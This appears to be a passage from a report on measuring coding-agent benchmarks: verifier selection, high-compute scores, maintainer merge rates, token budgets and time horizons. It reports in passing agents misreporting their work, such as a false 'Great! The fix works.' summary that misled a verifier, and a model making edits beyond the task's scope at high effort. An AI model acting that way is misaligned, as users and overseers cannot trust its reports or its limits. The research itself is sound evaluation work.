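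In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why each kind of verifier fails. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified and ran it 26 times per task, which gave a pass@26 of 64.4%. Their test-based verifier used a second agent that explored the repository and wrote ten tests for the bug. This verifier discarded the patches that did worst on the existing tests, then counted how many of the new tests each remaining patch passed. Their model-based verifier was a smaller model trained to read a run and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the patch was correct.

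The test-based verifier and the model-based one both stopped improving after a few attempts, at 43.7% and 42.8% respectively. The tests often couldn't separate correct patches from incorrect ones. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others crashed or failed even on the official fix. On a small number of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", the researchers' term for tests that incorrect patches pass and correct ones fail.

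The model-based verifier had a different weakness. It relied partly on the agent's commentary, so an agent that is confidently wrong can mislead it. When Jain and colleagues removed the record of the run and left only the final patch, the verifier's score dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the hidden tests pass. In one failed run on SymPy, a mathematics library, the text that weighed most heavily in the verifier's mistaken "yes" was the agent's summary, which began "Great! The fix works."

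Combining the model's ratings with test results raised the score to 51.0%. The hybrid first kept only the patches the model rated highest, then ranked them by the number of tests passed. The model's rating, a number between 0 and 1, broke any ties. The first step protects against toxic tests, since a bad patch needs a high rating before it can benefit from one. The second step uses the results of running the patch instead of the agent's claims about it.

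Jain and colleagues also found that extra money can be better spent on checking than on more attempts. Going from 16 coding runs to 21 raised the hybrid's score from 47.6% to 48.4%. Adding five test-writing runs instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually cost much less. This fits the ceiling formula, in which more coding runs leave f unchanged and more tests reduce it.

### How much of the gap selection closes

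A simple way to compare these results is the share of the available gain that a selection rule keeps:

(selected score − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1).

Choosing an answer at random keeps 0% of the gain on average, and choosing with the hidden tests keeps 100%. The table applies this measure to SWE-bench Verified. For pools that mix several systems, the pass@1 column shows the systems' average score.

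| Experiment and selection rule | n | pass@1 | Selected | pass@n | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues, tests only | 10 | 45.8% | 53.0% | 69.8% | 30% |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, tests and model | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, five systems | 5 | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |
| Jain and colleagues, tests only | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
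| Jain and colleagues, model only | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues, tests and model | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last row is from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which collected one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 and used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among them. The chosen patches scored 2.1 points above the average of the three models but only 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, above Claude Opus 4.5 alone. Bjarnason and colleagues saw larger differences between repeated runs of the same agent.

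The two mixed pools kept the smallest shares of the gain, possibly because their patches were already fairly good. Ehrlich and colleagues' pool combined four entries from the top of the public leaderboard with the output of CodeMonkeys after its own selection step, so most of the easily spotted wrong patches were probably already gone. With only two such pools, though, the result could also reflect which models and verifiers the researchers happened to use.

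Verifiers have improved since early 2025. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts what a test report would contain without running any code. Choosing among eight patches per task, this verifier raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. That is about three times the gain from two older verifiers on the same patches, which reached 59.4% (the model-based verifier from R2E-Gym) and 59.6%. Since pass@8 can't exceed 100%, the new verifier kept at least 29% of the available gain, and probably a good deal more. Its score was still rising at eight attempts, whereas the R2E-Gym verifier's score levelled off at around five.

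Better scoring may not solve the problem of runs agreeing on a wrong answer. *EGSS* (2026) describes patch selection as a key bottleneck and points out that several runs can converge on the same plausible but incorrect fix. Grouping patches by behaviour then favours the mistake. The runs share a model and an issue description, so an ambiguous sentence in the description can mislead all of them in the same way.

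Researchers could track progress more easily if they measured verifiers directly instead of inferring their quality from final scores. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides patches for such measurements, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. Running a set of tests on them gives the rates at which correct and incorrect patches pass, which are t and f in the ceiling formula. However, the labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, so a wrong patch that passes those tests counts as correct here too.

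### Best-of-n in published scores

Anthropic has published best-of-n scores for several models under the label "high compute". *Introducing Claude 4* describes the method but doesn't give the number of attempts. The company samples several attempts in parallel, discards patches that break the repository's visible regression tests, and uses an internal scoring model to choose among the rest, without using any information from the hidden tests.

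| Model | Standard score | High compute | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

The Sonnet 4.5 row gives the most reliable comparison, because Anthropic averaged its standard score over ten trials. Its gain in points is smaller than the earlier models' gains, partly because fewer tasks were left to solve. As a share of the remaining failures, the gain is in the same range as the others. Without pass@n, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the available gain the scoring model kept.

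According to Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores in the table, 63.7% and 70.3%, cover a subset of 489 tasks. Jain and colleagues list the standard score as 62.3%, which is what 63.7% becomes if the other 11 tasks count as failures. Comparing 62.3% with 70.3% therefore overstates the gain as 8.0 points, when it is 6.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* advertised the model with the 70.3% score.

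The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation of the Claude 4 results arguably misleading because some of the scores came from a version that users couldn't access. The complaint is fair from a customer's point of view. A subscriber who sends Claude one request gets roughly the performance that the standard score measures, and reproducing the higher score would cost several times as much and require a scoring model that Anthropic has not released.

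But the higher score is useful to someone who wants to know what the model can do with a large budget. If the verifier has no access to the answers, a best-of-n score shows what a determined user could achieve without them, which neither pass@1 nor pass@n does. Outside developers can build similar systems. Trae, a coding tool, reached first place on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in 2025 by generating patches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. It filtered the patches with the project's regression tests, and a selector agent made the final choice.

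More recent reporting has moved towards averages. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials at maximum effort unless otherwise noted. They therefore estimate pass@1, not best-of-n performance. Maximum effort still uses a lot of inference compute, but it does so within each run.

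Best-of-n can now add little on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on it in those averages, and by September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple scaffold, at $1.29 per task. That score is 15 points above Anthropic's high-compute score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier and leaves only 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved.

Harder benchmarks leave more room for selection to improve the score. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of the long chained tasks in Multi-step SWE in a single run and 31.9% within four runs. If selection kept between a quarter and a half of that gain, as in the experiments above, choosing one of four runs would score between 22% and 25%. This estimate is rough because a verifier would have to judge up to 15 dependent steps instead of a single fix.

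### Passing tests and writing good code

In all of these scores, a patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code apply a wider standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

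Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

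Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. This difference matters for best-of-n because a patch that passes the hidden tests without fixing the bug is a false positive of the official scorer. Even pass@n, which uses those tests to choose, is therefore subject to the ceiling described above, and its apparent gains will include some patches that don't work.

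A clumsy but correct patch is a smaller problem, and selection might help with it. If three of eight patches pass every available test, the system could submit the one that best follows the project's style, though a scoring model trained only to predict test results won't do this reliably. Style may also be evidence of correctness. Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives were less readable than correct solutions on all their measures, such as following the requested naming convention.

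In METR's study, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. The review was also somewhat artificial because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

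METR also checked whether the automated tests reject good patches, which would make the models look worse than they are. It reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, a Hacker News thread about METR's note, one developer described asking GPT-5.4 for a small Rust tool that extracts column names from database queries. The code worked, but it was about 480 lines long and hard to follow. After the developer suggested simplifications, the second version was easier to read but grew to more than 600 lines. This is only one anecdote, but it supports METR's view that feedback helps and suggests that one round may not be enough.

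It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Across the five models, the automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no trend. AI Paper Delta's *Are LLM merge rates not getting better?* discusses a later reanalysis, but five models from 2024 and 2025 are too few to settle the question, and they predate the models that now score above 95%.

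Some benchmarks have started to measure quality separately. Snorkel AI (2026) reports two scores for its Senior SWE-Bench. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass behavioural tests, and the "tasteful" solve rate also accounts for bloated code and departures from the project's usual practice. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest basic solve rate, with a pass@1 of 62.1%.

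## What happens to the score when an agent may use more tokens?

Suppose an agent can solve all 90 tasks in a benchmark if it has enough tokens. Thirty tasks need 0.5 million tokens each, thirty need 5 million and thirty need 50 million. The agent scores 33% with a cap of 1 million tokens per run, 67% with a cap of 10 million and 100% with a cap of 100 million.

A run that stops at its cap doesn't show how many more tokens the agent needed, or whether any number would have been enough. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is therefore a lower bound on what the agent can do, as UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) points out. In the institute's own cybersecurity tests, agents solved around 8% of the tasks only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million.

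It's harder to tell when a score has stopped rising. In the example, the score stays at 67% if the tester raises the cap from 10 million tokens to 20 million or even 40 million, but the agent could solve the remaining third of the tasks with a bigger budget. Real benchmarks have tasks of many sizes, so their curves are smoother, but a flat stretch still shows only that the score didn't rise across the budgets the tester tried.

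### Measuring the whole curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI published in June 2026, measured such curves for six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Two of its five main benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, test software work. SWE-Bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, with larger fixes that usually span several files. The other three benchmarks cover mathematics (FrontierMath), medicine (HealthBench) and expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam). The researchers also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to twelve.

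Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. The token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run and covered input, output and reasoning. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it. The agent could submit up to 999 times per run. After each submission, the agent received a standard prompt to consider whether its approach was right, and then either refine the answer or try something substantially different.

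The two conditions differed in what the agent was told after submitting an answer. Without feedback, it received the same message ("Your answer has been saved") whether the answer was right or wrong. With oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct according to the official scorer, and the run ended at the first correct one. In both conditions, a run also ended when the agent used up its tokens, or when a small judging model classified the last three or more submissions as essentially the same.

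To turn the runs into a curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best result. For run i, call that result s_i (1 for a solved coding task, 0 otherwise) and the token count κ_i. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark's curve is the average over all runs. A run that solves its task after 4 million tokens adds nothing to the score at 1 million and counts in full at 10 million. One experiment with a high cap therefore gives the score at every lower cap, as long as the agent would have worked the same way under the lower cap. The curve cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit for a correct submission whatever the agent does next.

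They measured the remaining growth at the cap as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the score in percentage points. This gives the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if growth continued at the same rate. They counted a curve as levelling off when g was below 1, which means that the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points. Each model had 500 runs per condition on SWE-Bench Pro, so two runs that first succeeded in the second half were enough to make a curve count as still rising. A difference that small could easily be luck, so the size of the gain tells more than the label.

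### Where the gain from more tokens lies

McFadyen and colleagues examined how much published evaluations miss by stopping early. Those evaluations often limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the researchers counted how many tokens each of their own runs had used when it reached the published limit. Terminal-Bench's time limits, which range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, corresponded to 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. The limits of 50 to 250 turns used for SWE-Bench Pro corresponded to 0.5 million to 16 million tokens.

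| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in this study | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (hard set) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

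The small gains on the two software benchmarks seem to conflict with the institute's post a month later. According to UK AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. UK AISI doesn't specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a quarter of the earlier score. The models ended up solving about two-thirds of the tasks, so even the second reading implies a gain of about 13 points, many times larger than 1.3.

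The two results differ because the post starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that published evaluations use, while the paper's comparison starts at the top. Most of the gain comes between those two budgets. An evaluator who already allows 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro would see almost no gain from a larger budget, but one who allows 50 turns may see a substantial gain. Two published scores for the same model could therefore differ by many points even though both evaluators used a normal budget.

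Ordinary Terminal-Bench runs are probably nearer the bottom of their range. The 3.3-hour limit applies only to the longest tasks, and the median limit is 15 minutes, which fits the high share of timeouts Buchanan and colleagues found.

The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench also understates the effect of more tokens, because the increase was only from 7.3 million to 10 million. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, compared with about one point on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still above the threshold in both conditions, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were above it in one condition each.

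How the runs ended explains much of this difference. With oracle feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 68.7% of runs ended with a correct answer, 31.0% ended because the agent kept submitting the same wrong answer, and 0.3% ran out of tokens. A larger budget could therefore have added at most 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, 13.2% of runs ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could have added up to 13 points.

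These bounds hold only for this setup. A different scaffold might stop an agent from repeating itself, which could let it make use of more tokens. The study used one simple scaffold, and GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether answers were the same, may have ended some runs too early. The scaffold also cut off any command after three minutes, so an agent compiling a large program could hit that limit however many tokens it had left. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

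### What newer models gain from a large budget

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the progress into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run typically takes. They then estimated how each part changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the change these estimates imply from the oldest model to the newest.

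| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |

Newer models had little room to solve new tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, because every model already solved 71 of the 100 tasks at least twice. Most of the progress there was in reliability. On Terminal-Bench, the newer models also solved new tasks, most of them hard.

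The token savings may be underestimates, since newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take longer. On only the tasks that all six models could solve, the savings grew to 39% on Terminal-Bench and 22% on SWE-Bench Pro. Across all the benchmarks, though, the efficiency gains were less consistent than gains in reach and reliability, and newer models didn't use significantly fewer tokens on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

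On Terminal-Bench, newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, so a test with a small budget would understate progress between generations. On SWE-Bench Pro this tendency was weak. A small budget can also distort estimates of time horizons, because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages don't show.

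### Letting the agent submit again

Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench generally score a single submission per run. Allowing more submissions raised scores much more than increasing the token budget beyond the usual range. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average score rose 14.4 points, from about 53% at the first submission to about 67% when any correct submission counted. On Terminal-Bench, it rose 10.4 points, from about 55% to about 66%.

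| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |

On SWE-Bench Pro, 90% of the gain came within three or four submissions. Terminal-Bench agents needed five submissions to reach the same share with feedback and fourteen without it.

Oracle feedback significantly raised the share of runs that eventually succeeded on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on Terminal-Bench. This may be because a Terminal-Bench agent can often check whether its program works, while SWE-Bench Pro's hidden tests may check behaviour that the agent hasn't thought of. Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the agent searching after a wrong answer. Successful agents didn't need fewer submissions with feedback, and on SWE-Bench Pro they needed slightly more.

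A score with oracle feedback is a kind of pass@k within one run, because the agent can keep guessing until the hidden tests pass. Like pass@k, it is realistic mainly for users with a reliable checker.

The scores without feedback also overstate the agent's performance, though less obviously. Suppose an agent submits a correct patch and then replaces it with a wrong one. A user would receive the wrong patch, but the study counts the task as solved because the evaluator credits the best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored only the first submission or only the last, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

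On SWE-Bench Pro, however, agents that reached a correct patch kept it, so the last submission was about as good as the best one. This suggests that a user could get most of the 12.7 points without hidden tests by asking the agent to reconsider its work a few times. Part of that gain may be artificial, because an agent that expects more chances might submit its first attempt earlier.

### One long run or ten short ones

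McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs in parallel that each used a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved by the parallel runs if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Difference | Ten runs pull ahead at a total of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 points | 23–30 million |
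| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 points | 5–10 million |

Pass@10 can be lower than pass@1 when the ten runs share the token budget of the single run. This could not happen in earlier sections, where every run had the same budget and extra runs could only help. In the example with 90 tasks, one run of 10 million tokens per task solves 60 tasks. Ten runs of 1 million tokens each solve only the 30 easiest, because the next group needs 5 million tokens in a single run. Pass@1 is therefore 67%, and pass@10 is 33%.

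If a full-length run solves a task with probability q and a short run with probability p, ten short runs do better when

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ > q.

For q = 0.5, this requires p to be above 0.067. Ten short runs can therefore be better than one long run even when each short run is much less likely to succeed. Splitting fails on tasks where a run has almost no chance of succeeding with a tenth of the budget. This explains why ten runs did worse at small totals and did better only once each run had about 2.3 to 3 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, or 0.5 to 1 million on Terminal-Bench.

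The advantage of splitting the token budget across several runs shrank for newer models, especially on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse there with ten short runs than with one long one, even at the full 10 million tokens. Newer models benefit more from a long run, so cutting it short lowers their scores more.

The comparison also favors ten runs because the hidden tests identify the successful one, and most users wouldn't have those tests. A developer would have to choose one of the ten patches. If selection keeps only a quarter to a half of the gain, as in the previous section, splitting the budget would help the developer little and could easily make the result worse.

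Equal token totals don't mean equal cost, either. In the worked example at the start of the report, a run of about 10 million tokens took 100 turns and cost $3.98. A run of 1 million tokens still takes 31 turns, because each turn has less conversation to reread. Ten such runs take 310 turns and cost about $8.06, so splitting the budget roughly triples the turns and doubles the cost. Compaction would narrow the difference by shortening the conversation in the 10-million-token run.

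*When Agents Slow Down* offers a rule for how long each run should be. It rates solutions on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one tester makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, all with the same agent and budget, the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from the first tester. Making ten times as many attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points. A run is worth extending as long as a tenfold increase in its length would add more than that, after which it is better to start new runs. Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each further increase peaked early and then shrank. The rule again assumes that someone can identify the best attempt.

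Long runs have a clearer advantage when the agent gets useful feedback as it works. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared strategies on 15 hard coding tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks (counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded), while an agent that revised its code in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the revising agent solved 93% and independent attempts solved 78%. With 20,000 tokens, the revising agent solved nearly all the tasks. The tasks were tiny by current standards, so the token counts don't carry over to work on real repositories, but the results show how quickly the better strategy can change with the budget.

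A run can also continue from an earlier run's code without seeing its conversation. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, reports giving the model five successive sessions of up to 1 million tokens each. Each session started with an empty context but continued from the previous session's code. The average share of hidden tests passed rose from 83% after the first session to 93% after the fifth. Claude Opus 4.8 also gained ten points, from 80% to 90%. These averages include partly correct programs, so they don't show how many programs were completely correct.

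### When more effort lowers the score

A higher token cap can't lower a score that gives credit for any correct submission, but higher reasoning effort can, because it changes how the agent works from the first step. The clearest example comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built to test whether maintainers would accept an agent's code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and set the grading criteria for each. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others are weighted and add up to a score. The criteria cover correctness, code quality and scope, which means that a patch should change only what it needs to. A scope check may limit which files the agent can edit or how many lines it can change, and it can be a blocker.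 Cognition runs each model five times per task at every effort setting and reports the setting with the best average.

Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, the second-lowest of its five settings, with 53.4% on the 100-task main set. Anthropic notes a decline above high effort. At those settings, the model tended to make changes the task didn't require, such as refactoring nearby code, and the grader penalised these. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance at half the token price* gives an example from one of the benchmark's developers. Opus 5 fixed a problem at low effort by changing a single character, but at the second-highest setting it also refactored 34 surrounding lines.

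This is a failure by the benchmark's standard, and many maintainers would agree, since the reviewers in METR's study also rejected patches that worked but were verbose. But it doesn't show that the model gets worse at programming when it thinks for longer. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks. It still reported the lower scores, which were measured without that instruction. A user who runs the model at maximum effort with an ordinary prompt would also get the extra edits.

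The decline doesn't affect every model. In results Digital Applied quotes from an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, while GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5–6% at every setting. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which draws on Cognition's data from October 2026, shows the newer Claude Opus 5.5 again scoring highest at medium effort (54.6%) and GPT-6 Astra scoring highest at maximum effort. Testing every model at the same effort setting therefore puts some at a disadvantage.

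Some apparent declines are probably just noise. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks from the makers of Terminal-Bench, Anthropic measured these averages for Opus 5 over five runs per task:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens compared with xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 64% fewer |
| High | 39% | 19% fewer |
| Xhigh | 44.4% | – |
| Max | 43% | not given |

The company considers the last difference, 1.4 points, to be within the noise. The formula for run-to-run luck supports this. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, luck alone gives each average a standard error of about 2 points. But the 19-point gain from low to xhigh effort is far too large to be luck. Xhigh effort used nearly three times as many output tokens as low effort.

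### Runs that stall and runs that stop too soon

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to a solution. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of chip layout tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 already used many tokens on small circuits, which left it less room for extra work on larger ones. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a study of a long coding contest in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving.

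A tester would therefore like to know which runs were stuck when they hit the limit and which were close to finishing. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a study by the spending-management software company Ramp, tested whether a model can tell. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a limit of 50,000 tokens, which is very tight for an agent. Ramp also checked what happened when the runs could continue past the limit, then chose 100 runs that had reached it, 50 that would have succeeded with more budget and 50 that would have failed.

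Ramp chose the even split to make the test fair, so it doesn't mean that half of all interrupted runs would have succeeded. The share that would succeed depends on the limit and the tasks. In Smékal's experiment, nearly all the interrupted runs succeeded under a higher limit. In the oracle-feedback runs on SWE-Bench Pro, hardly any reached the limit.

Six models then judged each of Ramp's 100 runs from a summary of the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. Each model had to approve more spending if it estimated the chance of success at above 50%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

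| Judging model | Approved runs that would succeed | Denied runs that would fail | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 40% | 49% |

With 100 runs, luck could plausibly explain any score below about 60%, so only Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 clearly did better than guessing, and even they were wrong about a third of the time. All six models made the right decision every time when Ramp told them the true probability for each run, so their arithmetic wasn't the problem. The models were also easy to mislead. GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy fell to 6% when a supposed colleague gave the wrong recommendation.

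The working agents were no better at managing their own limits. Ramp put a running count of tokens in the prompt and warned that going over the limit would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages, across several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and the success rate and spending barely changed. Agents given a tool for requesting more tokens never used it in over 5,000 turns. When Ramp forced agents at the limit to choose whether to continue, they continued 97% of the time if that was the default and 79% if the wording was neutral.

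If agents work the same way whatever their budget, a tester can calculate the scores for smaller token caps from a single set of long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Predicting the scores for larger caps from short runs is much harder. Neither the agent nor an outside model can reliably tell whether an interrupted run would have succeeded, so the surest way to find out is to let it continue.

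## How much inference do tasks of days or weeks need?

Letting an interrupted run continue takes little compute when the task would take a programmer twenty minutes. But some benchmarks now include programs that would take a programmer weeks or months to write, and for these a tester needs a rough idea in advance of how many tokens a serious attempt requires. Testers usually start from the time a skilled person would need, which is also the basis of METR's time horizons.

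### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper's tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained and can be scored automatically.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to finish as quickly as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

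The agent then makes its six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours therefore has an 80% horizon of two hours if b is 1, and four hours if b is 2.

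METR's final check is whether the model had enough tokens, which matters most for the longest tasks. If agents run out of tokens on those tasks, the success curve drops too early and the estimated time horizon is too short.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It also can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer in the first hours of a contract. Someone who already knew the codebase would be quicker.

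METR also requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or parallel runs could each solve one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### Estimates beyond 16 hours

To measure where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and these are now hard to find. In early 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

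Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6 and shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Both new figures were within the old, wide margins of error. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

METR's estimate for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, was even less precise, at about 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

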